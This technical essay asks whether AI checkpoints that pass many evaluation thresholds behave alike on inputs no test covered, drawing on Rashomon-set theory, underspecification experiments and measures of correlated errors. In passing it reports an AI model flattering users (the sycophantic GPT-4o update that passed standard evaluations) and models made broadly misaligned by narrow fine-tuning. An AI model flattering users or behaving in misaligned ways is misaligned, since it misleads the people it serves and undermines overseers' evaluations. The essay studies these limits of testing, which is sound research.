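# Whether passing many evaluation thresholds makes AI models behave alike on untested inputs

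## The question and its terms

A company that builds an AI model usually ends up with many versions of it and releases one. A training run saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and engineers make further variants by changing the data or settings in the last stages of training. Suppose a developer has 300 checkpoints and thirty evaluations. It runs every evaluation on every checkpoint and rejects any checkpoint that scores too low on even one, which leaves thirteen. Users will then send the released model millions of requests that were not in any of the evaluations. To what extent does passing all thirty evaluations determine how the thirteen checkpoints would respond to those requests? The developer's choice matters little if they would all respond in much the same way, but otherwise it is choosing between behaviours it has never observed.

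Developers routinely make choices like this. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a developer typically ends a project with several variants that have similar overall scores but are better at different tasks. The paper counts 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers, before releasing Llama 4. Developers also run many tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that lists more than thirty capability tests, in addition to safety and alignment tests.

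### Candidates, evaluations and thresholds

The *candidate pool* is the set of models, checkpoints or variants a developer chooses from. An *evaluation* gives a model a set of inputs and scores its outputs. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) defines evaluation more broadly, as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, to inform decisions about their use. The anticipating part matters here because people run evaluations to learn how a model will behave on inputs beyond those tested.

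A *threshold* is the score a developer asks for on an evaluation. It can be hard, so that a miss rejects the candidate whatever its other scores, or soft, so that strengths elsewhere can outweigh the miss. The *surviving set* is the candidates that meet every threshold applied so far, and *filtering* means rejecting the failing candidates without changing any of them. With hard thresholds this has a simple form. Write C for the pool, sᵢ(m) for candidate m's score on evaluation i, and tᵢ for the threshold on that evaluation. After k evaluations the surviving set is

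Sₖ = {m ∈ C : sᵢ(m) ≥ tᵢ for every i from 1 to k}.

Adding an evaluation can remove members from Sₖ but can never add any. Membership depends on whether each candidate meets fixed thresholds, not on how similar the candidates are to each other, so a checkpoint that scores 71 and one that scores 99 both pass a threshold of 70. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) uses a stricter criterion, grouping two models together when their results differ by no more than a chosen margin on every metric in a list. The pair exhibits "multiplicity" if their results differ by more than a chosen margin on some further metric.

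Scores are also noisy, so whether a model near a threshold passes can depend on chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Chatbot Arena under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Only the first would have passed a threshold of 1,060.

Some thresholds in developers' documents mark a level of danger rather than a passing score. When a model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons capability, the company responds with safeguards such as classifiers and access controls. Reaching such a threshold does not necessarily remove a model from the pool of candidates.

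### Two kinds of unseen input

If an evaluation uses 500 arithmetic word problems from a large bank, a 501st problem from that bank is an untested input, but it is the same kind of input as the tested ones. A request to divide an inheritance between quarrelling siblings may need the same arithmetic, but it is an *off-distribution input*, an input of a kind the tests did not sample.

Ordinary sampling theory largely covers fresh draws. If a model gets 90% on 500 randomly drawn problems, its score on the whole bank will be within about three points of that, with 95% confidence. The guarantee weakens if a developer uses the same problems to choose among candidates, because the top score is partly luck. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied this kind of selection in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their main collection held 1,038 checkpoints from 75 runs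 of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples), and within a typical run the best checkpoint beat the worst by 3.5 percentage points. In 60 mathematical runs, they chose checkpoints on one set of problems and tested them on another. Raising the number of selection problems from 32 to just over 300 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.32 points, but that checkpoint beat the last one in the run by only 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Developers therefore could not turn much of the spread between checkpoints into better results, even on fresh draws.

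Sampling theory offers no comparable guarantee for off-distribution inputs. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. They performed almost identically on the standard test images, but their accuracy varied far more on some sets of corrupted images, such as pixelated or blurred ones. This is a case of underspecification, in which a training and testing procedure can produce many models that score alike but behave differently on other inputs.

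*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural-network researcher, points out that sorting inputs into "same kind" and "different kind" is crude. It matters both how far an input is from the tested ones and in what direction. A blurred photograph differs slightly from a sharp one, while a task that runs unsupervised for a day differs greatly from a one-line question. A claim about "off-distribution behaviour" is hard to assess without knowing how the new inputs differ from the tested ones.

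Developers can move some off-distribution inputs into the tests. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a small case of this, involving a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. Its developers tested the last five checkpoints on 100 text segments unlike the training data, then tried those that remained on live traffic. All five were within three points of one another on the main accuracy measure. The team released the checkpoint from step 2,000 but acknowledged that someone repeating the comparison from the published numbers would pick step 2,200.

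### Behaving well and behaving alike

Models that pass the thresholds may all behave well without behaving alike, or behave alike without behaving well, though the two claims are easy to confuse. A developer checks whether the models behave well by comparing each one with a standard, and whether they behave alike by comparing them only with each other.

Models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a group of models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Pooling their votes therefore helped little. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

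A model can also pass testing with a fault that nobody tested for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had done well on the company's standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Any other candidate with the same fault would have passed just as easily, and a developer comparing the two would have been reassured by their similarity.

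Good models can also differ. When someone asks whether to leave a secure job, one model may lay out the finances and another may ask what the person wants from the next ten years, and a careful reader could approve of both answers. Such differences are harmless for many purposes, but a developer who has closely studied one model that passed the evaluations cannot assume that the findings hold for the others.

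### Measuring how alike two models are

The simplest measure is the *disagreement rate*, the share of inputs on which two models give different outputs. Researchers can use it on inputs that have no answer key, though with free text they first have to decide what counts as different. High accuracy limits this rate, since two models that each score 95% on questions with one right answer can disagree on at most 10% of them. Low disagreement on the tests therefore results partly from passing them.

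*Agreement when both models are wrong* avoids that problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure because two accurate models often agree simply by both being correct. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

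*Correlation of failures* captures whether two models fail on the same questions, whatever they answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out a common version called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies, and c_exp is the share expected if their failures were unrelated. The correction for chance is large, since c_exp is 82% for two models at 90% accuracy and 50% for two at 50% accuracy. k is 1 when the models fail on exactly the same questions, 0 when their overlap matches chance, and negative when each tends to succeed where the other fails. When the two accuracies are equal, k equals the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two records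 of failure.

A made-up test of ten questions with four options each shows how the measures can give different results. Models W, X, Y and Z all score six out of ten. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Question | Correct | W | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B | B | B | B | **D** |
| 2 | D | D | D | D | **A** |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | **C** |
| 4 | C | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | B | B | B | B | B |
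| 6 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 7 | D | **A** | **A** | **B** | D |
| 8 | C | **B** | **B** | **D** | C |
| 9 | A | **D** | **D** | **C** | A |
| 10 | B | **C** | **C** | **A** | **C** |

| Pair | Disagreement rate | Agreement when both are wrong | Correlation of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W and X | 0% | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| W and Y | 40% | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |
| W and Z | 60% | 1 of 1 | −0.25 |

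All four models pass a threshold of 60%. W and X are indistinguishable on this test. W and Y get the same questions wrong but never give the same wrong answer, so they score the maximum on a measure of whether models fail on the same questions and the minimum on a measure of whether they give the same wrong answers. W and Z disagree on most of the test, but their agreement when both are wrong is perfect because question 10 is the only one they both get wrong.

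Two refinements address these oddities. Goel and colleagues propose a chance-adjusted score that treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and can also use the probability each model gave to every option. Computed from the chosen answers alone, the score is 1.00 for W and X, 0.32 for W and Y, and −0.02 for W and Z, which is close to what unrelated models would get. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) still counts shared wrong answers but divides by the number of questions that at least one of the models missed. For W and Z, this gives 1 of 7 instead of the misleading "1 of 1". The paper also cautions that there are some wrong options nearly every model tends to choose, and two models that both choose one of them may have little else in common.

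### The case for narrowing

There is a natural argument that models that pass many thresholds should behave alike. Candidate models can be sorted into kinds, with two models in the same kind if they would do the same thing on nearly all inputs, tested or untested. Each evaluation removes the kinds that do badly on it. After thirty evaluations, only the kinds that do well on all thirty remain, and there should be few of them. Models drawn from a few kinds will mostly agree, including on inputs that no test covered.

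If nine-tenths of the candidates that reach each evaluation pass it, about 4% of the pool (0.9³⁰) remains after thirty evaluations, which gives the thirteen survivors out of 300. But the argument also requires the number of kinds to shrink, and this calculation counts only checkpoints.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) come closest to stating this argument in print, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They reason that each task a model must handle adds a constraint, so fewer internal representations (the patterns of numbers by which a model encodes its inputs) can serve many tasks than can serve a few. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks also encoded images more alike. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the idea under controlled conditions by training small models on seven geometric tasks about the positions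 of 5,075 cities. Models that learned two or three tasks developed more similar representations than models that learned one, even when the compared models shared no tasks. Park calls this partial evidence because the experiment varied the tasks but not the architecture. Both papers concern how training affects a model's internals. Extending the idea to the behaviour of finished models that a developer only selects among depends on three premises.

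The evaluations have to differ from one another, because a second evaluation that fails exactly the same checkpoints as the first removes no more checkpoints from the pool. If all thirty evaluations rejected the same tenth of the pool, 270 checkpoints would remain instead of thirteen.

Tested behaviour also has to be informative about untested behaviour. *The limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that a finite set of examples supports a prediction about other inputs only when combined with assumptions. Here the assumption is that whatever makes a checkpoint fail a test, such as a coding test, also affects how it handles requests unlike that test. If there were no such link, a developer could discard nine-tenths of the pool without reducing the variety of untested behaviour.

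Finally, the argument holds only if the developer filters candidates without altering them. Discarding a failing checkpoint also removes its behaviour on untested inputs, and the argument depends on that removal. If engineers instead retrain the checkpoint until it passes, a changed version joins the survivors, possibly with its untested behaviour intact. Real development mixes filtering and altering. According to OpenAI's description of its 2025 process, engineers test many small training changes separately, combine them into one updated model, and only then evaluate that model for launch.

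## What a set of passed tests leaves open

The argument for narrowing depends on the assumption that few kinds of model do well on every test. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied a simpler form of that assumption for more than twenty years, usually with one test instead of thirty. They compare models with nearly equal scores and look for differences that don't appear in the scores.

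### Rashomon sets

A *Rashomon set* contains every model whose score lies within a chosen tolerance of a reference score, usually the best score available. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, define the set in terms of loss, a measure of error averaged over inputs:

R(H, ε) = {h ∈ H : L(h) ≤ ε}.

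Here H is the class of models under consideration, L(h) is the loss of model h, and ε is the largest loss allowed. With a single evaluation, this set closely resembles the surviving set, except that H includes every model the training method could produce, while a developer's pool includes only the models actually trained. Thirteen surviving checkpoints are a small sample from a much larger set. Nobody can list the whole set for a large neural network, so researchers usually train the same model several times with different random choices and compare the results.

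The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term to the field in 2001. Hsu and Calmon recount his experiment, in which he retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

A large Rashomon set does not by itself mean varied behaviour, because a million models could differ in their parameters and still give identical answers. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore separates the number of near-optimal models from *predictive multiplicity*, the extent to which those models disagree on individual inputs. Two common measures of predictive multiplicity compare alternative models with a baseline, such as the model a developer plans to release. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of inputs on which any single alternative differs from the baseline. *Ambiguity*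 is the share of inputs on which at least one alternative differs from it. If twelve other models that passed the tests each differ from the baseline on 2% of inputs, with no overlap between them, discrepancy is 2% and ambiguity is 24%.

Ambiguity matters most to the people a model makes decisions about. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, point out that if a model makes errors, another model can make the same number of errors about different people. One hiring model may reject an applicant whom an equally accurate model would accept. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets, and that providers should therefore tell their customers which cases equally good models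 disagree on.

Most formal definitions match models on loss alone, but the one by Ganesh and colleagues uses a list of metrics. Models that match on that list can still differ on another metric, such as their individual predictions, explanations, fairness between groups, or accuracy on off-distribution inputs. Two checkpoints can therefore match on thirty evaluations and differ on a thirty-first. How often and how much they differ depends on how the tested inputs relate to the new ones.

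### What passing guarantees on the tested kind of input

The limit that accuracy puts on disagreement has a general form. On questions with one right answer, two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate d cannot exceed the sum of their error rates e:

d(h₁, h₂) ≤ e(h₁) + e(h₂).

Two models reach this limit only if they never err on the same question. Models with a common origin usually stay far below it. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, five times on each of several tasks. They changed only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy averaged 85.05%. Two models with that accuracy could disagree on up to 29.9% of questions, but the average pair disagreed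 on 5.2%. On QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the limit was 10.9% and the average disagreement was 3.2%.

The guarantee is weaker for the whole set of models that pass than for any pair of them. If thirteen models each err on 5% of inputs, no two can disagree on more than 10% of inputs, but there could be as many as 65% of inputs on which at least one model is wrong. The bound also does not apply to open-ended requests such as career advice, where good answers can differ.

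A developer sees only test results, not the true error rates in this bound. Suppose a model passes 200 tests drawn at random from one kind of input. If it fails on a share p of such inputs, its chance of passing every test is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on less than about 1.5% of inputs of that kind.

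The claim holds only for a model that the developer chose before seeing the results. Suppose the developer has 1,000 candidates, each of which fails on 1% of inputs. Each passes all 200 tests with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4%, so about 134 pass by luck. They are no better than the 866 that failed. If every candidate fails on 2% of inputs, about 18 still pass, and the 1.5% figure is false for all of them.

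The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk of error among the 1,000 candidates. Solving (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.00005 gives an upper limit of about 4.8% on the failure rate, which holds for all survivors at once. Bringing the limit back down to 1.5% takes about 660 tests instead of 200. The required number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the pool size, so large pools are manageable as long as the new inputs resemble the tests.

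Even then, the choice among the 134 lucky models can matter. Each fails on 1% of inputs, so any two disagree on at most 2% of inputs with one right answer. But if their failures are independent, about 74% of inputs cause a failure in at least one of the 134 (1 − 0.99¹³⁴). The choice of which model to release then affects which users encounter failures, but not how many failures occur.

Chance can also make models that pass the same tests look more different than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT, an early Google language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller size, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar sentences was only 0.21 points, so most of the spread came from the particular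 sentences in the test. For the larger size, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on unlimited sentences, so nearly all of the spread reflected real differences between the models.

### What changes off distribution

None of these guarantees covers inputs of a different kind. The standard result for that case comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who studied models that give yes-or-no answers. Write d_old for the disagreement rate on the tested kind of input and d_new for the rate on the new kind. For any two models in a class H,

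d_new(h₁, h₂) ≤ d_old(h₁, h₂) + Δ,

where Δ is the largest value of |d_new(h, h′) − d_old(h, h′)| for any pair h and h′ in H. The proof follows directly from the definition, since no pair's disagreement can change by more than the largest change among all pairs. Δ measures how differently the class can treat the two kinds of input.

If two models that passed the tests disagree on 4% of old inputs and Δ is 0.1, they disagree on at most 14% of new ones. If Δ is 1, the bound is 104%, which rules out nothing. Δ is 1 if the class contains even one pair of models that always agree on old inputs and always disagree on new ones. For example, if the tests are in English and the new requests are in Finnish, a flexible enough class will include two models that give identical answers in English and opposite answers in Finnish. This pair makes Δ equal 1 even if nobody has trained either model, because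 the bound covers every model the class could contain.

A large Δ therefore shows that agreement on the tests does not guarantee agreement elsewhere, but it is not evidence that the models that actually passed disagree. Restricting the class can restore the guarantee. If every model in H first translated the Finnish request into English and then answered it as it would any English request, and the translated requests resembled the tests, Δ would be close to zero. Such a restriction expresses mathematically the premise that tested behaviour must be informative about untested behaviour.

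Estimating Δ requires no answer key, since it concerns only agreement between models. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate it from unlabelled inputs, but the number of inputs required depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For VC dimension v and m inputs from each source, their bound adds an estimation error of

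4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where δ is the accepted chance that the estimate fails. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, this term stays above 1 until m reaches roughly 670 million. For flexible neural networks, the method is rarely useful without further assumptions.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that a model's error on new inputs is at most its error on old inputs plus Δ plus λ, the lowest combined error on both kinds of input that any single model in the class achieves. When λ is large, no model in the class does well on both, and testing on old inputs cannot identify a model that does well on new ones. The bound on disagreement does not include λ because models can agree while all being wrong. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) raises this as a problem for systems that use agreement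 between models to decide which cases a human should review.

Good scores do carry over when the change in inputs is small enough. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) includes a theorem to this effect, which uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the divergence from the old distribution to the new one is at most ε²/8, every model that scores within ε/2 of the best model on old inputs stays within ε of the best on new inputs. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.00125, which would allow an even mixture of two kinds of request to shift to about 52.5% and 47.5%, or an entirely new kind to make up about one request in 800. The theorem only bounds scores relative to the best available model, so all the models could get worse together, or they could keep similar scores while making errors on different inputs.

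### Image and medical models with equal scores

The theory allows equally good models to diverge, but experiments are needed to show whether they do. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments and is the full study behind the fifty image classifiers described earlier. It distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data contain a misleading cue. For example, if doctors draw ink marks beside skin lesions they judge cancerous, every accurate model may learn to look for ink and then fail in the same way on unmarked skin. With underspecification, models from identical training procedures fail in different ways.

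In a standard model of epidemics, equally good fits can produce different forecasts. The model's two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with D = 5 gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does a rate of 0.15 with D = 20. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first peaks with about 6% of the population infected and the second with about 30%. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the arbitrary starting value of the fitting procedure determined the forecast, and some forecasts' peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

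The 50 image classifiers were copies of ResNet-50, a standard design. The team also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images. It then tested both groups on corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Standard deviations across models, in percentage points, are in brackets.

| Measure | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
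| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, standard images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy, pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Accuracy, ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Disagreement between pairs, standard images | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Disagreement between pairs, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 models varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones. The models' ranking on standard images was a poor predictor of which would do best on corrupted ones.

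Much of the models' extra disagreement on ObjectNet is what harder images would produce anyway, because the models also made far more errors there. On both ObjectNet and standard images, disagreement was about a third of the summed error rates for ResNet-50 and about a quarter for BiT. A permutation test gives better evidence of real differences between the models. On ObjectNet, their accuracies varied more than randomly scattered errors would explain (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and lower for BiT), but on standard images they did not.

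Each medical experiment used ten models. In one, the models detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and differed only in their random initialisation for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed clearly on the new one.

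The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten skin-condition classifiers differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall, but chance could explain most of this. Only one of the four skin types examined showed variation that looked systematic (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

They also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, all of which did about equally well on British participants in a large health study. Performance on this group had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with performance on participants of other backgrounds, so choosing the predictor that did best on the British participants would have helped very little with the others.

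### One hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All the runs started from the same pre-trained BERT and used the same training data, MNLI. They differed only in the initial weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples.

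On new MNLI examples, the 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on another 526. A developer with a threshold of 83% would have passed every model, and the individual answers would have made the models look nearly interchangeable.

The researchers then used HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it contains the same words. This often works on MNLI, but it leads a model to conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on examples that swapped subject and object, and from 4% to 76% on a related set with prepositional phrases.

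The models diverged on only some inputs outside the training distribution. On passive sentences designed to defeat the same shortcut, every model scored between 0% and 4%. Where the shortcut gave the right answer, all the models scored close to 100% in most categories. The wide spread appeared mainly in one of HANS's six broad categories. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions were equally good on MNLI, and that small random differences decided which one each training run reached.

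Later work found a similar division in the models' weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 models by whether one model's weights could be gradually changed into another's without producing much worse models along the way. The groups closely matched the division between models that used grammar and models that relied on shared words. Both kinds had passed MNLI, so passing it had not narrowed the models to one kind.

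D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and varied the pre-training as well. They pre-trained five copies and fine-tuned each one 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main MNLI test, and the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07. Differences between the five pre-trained copies persisted through fine-tuning. Scores on most of the stress tests were also only weakly related to each other, so a developer who adds one stress test usually learns little about how a model would score on the others.

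### Newer language models

The spread persists in newer and larger language models, although the evidence is thinner and mixed. Repeating a training run is expensive, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that large models are rarely compared across several seeds. Even fewer studies hold ordinary test scores equal. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) criticises an earlier comparison of language models on several off-distribution tests for not controlling for the models' scores on the original task.

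The closest recent counterpart to the BERT experiment is in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which reports on a language model adapted to transcribe speech using 460 hours of recordings. The adaptation was run six times, each with a different seed. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, from a collection called LibriSpeech, the six versions' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection, they spanned 8.57 points. A version's score on LibriSpeech did not predict its score on Common Voice.

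Common Voice was also much harder, with an average error rate of 18.6%, compared with 1.1% on easy recordings of the familiar kind. But while the error rate rose 17-fold, the spread between versions rose more than 200-fold. The experiment also tested dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and is often suspected of causing such variation. With dropout turned off, 78% of the variation between seeds remained on the study's main measure of fairness.

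The pattern also appeared in Granite-Speech-8B, whose language component was four times as large. Its three versions differed by at most 0.06 points on familiar recordings but by up to 2.66 points on Common Voice. The smaller model's six versions had spanned 8.57 points there. Three versions would normally span only about two-thirds as much as six, which explains only part of the difference. The larger model may vary less, but three versions are too few to establish a trend.

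Seeds can also affect how readily a model complies with harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning each combination of model and dataset five times with different seeds. The harmfulness score varied most for a Llama model with one billion parameters, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, so the seed changed only the size of the increase. The comparison did not match the models on another score, so it is weaker evidence about how much models that pass the same thresholds can still differ.

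Some differences arise in pre-training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines models trained on addition and tested on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, runs with different seeds fell into two clusters, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a similar result by Zhao and colleagues for many language tasks, where models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it entirely. Larger models were more likely to succeed. A test of such a skill would separate the two groups cleanly, but without one, models from both groups could pass all the tests that were run.

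Other pre-training results suggest that larger models vary less. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds (a token is a word or piece of a word). The models' predictions quickly became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. Only the larger models' predictions later became more alike again. Agreement was more reliable for common tokens than for rare ones, so tests made mostly of ordinary text could overstate how alike the models are on other inputs. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pre-training runs, found that models of the same size had generally consistent accuracy across seeds. Only two runs were outliers on its benchmarks, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training.

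The clearest result against a wide spread in behavior comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice. They varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of each training update, and looked for a run that had learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better in general. They found no meaningful case, and the runs that had learned the advice equally well were alike mainly in being misaligned. Apparent differences between runs shrank as the number of evaluation samples increased, which suggests that much of the original variation was noise. The experiment does not directly contradict the speech results, because it varied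 schedules instead of seeds and matched runs on training loss instead of test scores.

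## When another test narrows behaviour and when it repeats what is known

Most of the experiments above matched models on one main test, but a developer with thirty evaluations applies many. Write S for the surviving set before a new test and S′ for the set after it. Since S′ lies inside S, any measure of disagreement d obeys

max d(m, m′) over pairs in S′ ≤ max d(m, m′) over pairs in S.

Every pair of models in S′ was already in S, and filtering does not change how any model behaves. The largest disagreement among the models that pass therefore cannot rise, provided the developer fixes the threshold in advance. The average can rise if the test removes mostly similar models and leaves a more varied group.

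### A pool of two types

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 candidate models of two types. Models of the same type always agree, while models of different types disagree on 40% of a set of off-distribution inputs. The rarer type makes up 10% of the pool. Its members pass any given test with probability 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the more common type. Within each type, passing one test does not change the chance of passing another. The expected numbers are as follows.

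| Tests passed | Rarer type | Commoner type | Chance that two random survivors differ in type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 18% |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 18% |
| 3 | 72.9 | 0.9 | 2.4% |

The first test rejects 820 candidates and raises the average chance that two remaining candidates differ on the off-distribution inputs from 7.2% to 20%. That average falls back to 7.2% after the second test and to about 1% after the third.

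Each test multiplies the odds of the rarer type by nine (0.9/0.1), taking them from 1:9 to 1:1, then 9:1, then 81:1. If p is the rarer type's share, two random survivors differ in type with probability 2p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, so a test raises average disagreement whenever it moves the mix closer to half and half. That tends to happen when few candidates do well at the start. If the type that usually passes had made up 90% of the pool, a single test would have cut the probability that two survivors differ from 18% to 2.4%.

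The first test was still useful if the developer wants the rarer type. It raised that type's share from 10% to 50%, so the models that passed were better on average, though less alike.

Unlike the average disagreement, the largest disagreement stays at 40% as long as at least one model of each type remains. Each of the 900 candidates of the more common type has a 0.1% chance of passing all three tests, so the chance that at least one passes is about 59%. If that happens, nearly all pairs of surviving models would agree, but a few would disagree as much as any pair in the original pool.

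All of this depends on the tests being independent. If the developer runs the first test again and every candidate gets the same result, all 180 survivors pass and the chance that two of them differ stays at 50%, however often the developer repeats the test. Real tests fall between full repetition and full independence. Suppose the second test reproduces the first result for a random half of the candidates and gives independent results for the other half. That chance falls only to 46%, compared with 18% for a fully independent test.

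### How much overlapping tests can explain

Most traits vary by degree, so a model with continuous scores is more realistic. Let T be an untested trait, such as how readily an AI model gives in to a user who is wrong, and let X₁ to Xₖ be scores on k tests. Assume that T and the scores are jointly normal across the pool, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Each score has correlation r with T, and any two scores have correlation ρ.

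Because the tests are interchangeable, the best prediction of T uses their plain average. That average has variance (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k and covariance r with T. Squaring the correlation between the two gives the share of the trait's variance that the tests explain:

R² = k r² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Among candidates with identical scores on every test, the trait still has variance 1 − R².

With r = 0.4 and ρ = 0.6, one test explains 16% of the variance, five explain 24% and twenty explain 26%. The second test adds four percentage points, while the twentieth adds 0.04. As the number of tests k grows, R² approaches r²/ρ, so no number of tests can explain more than 27%. Averaging many tests cancels what is peculiar to each and leaves the element they share. Once a developer has measured that element well, more tests of the same sort add little new information.

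Five independent tests with the same r of 0.4 explain 80% of the variance in the trait. Seven such tests are impossible, since they would explain 112%. Two candidates with identical scores on the twenty overlapping tests typically differ on the trait by 86% as much as two candidates picked at random, compared with 45% for two candidates with identical scores on the five independent tests.

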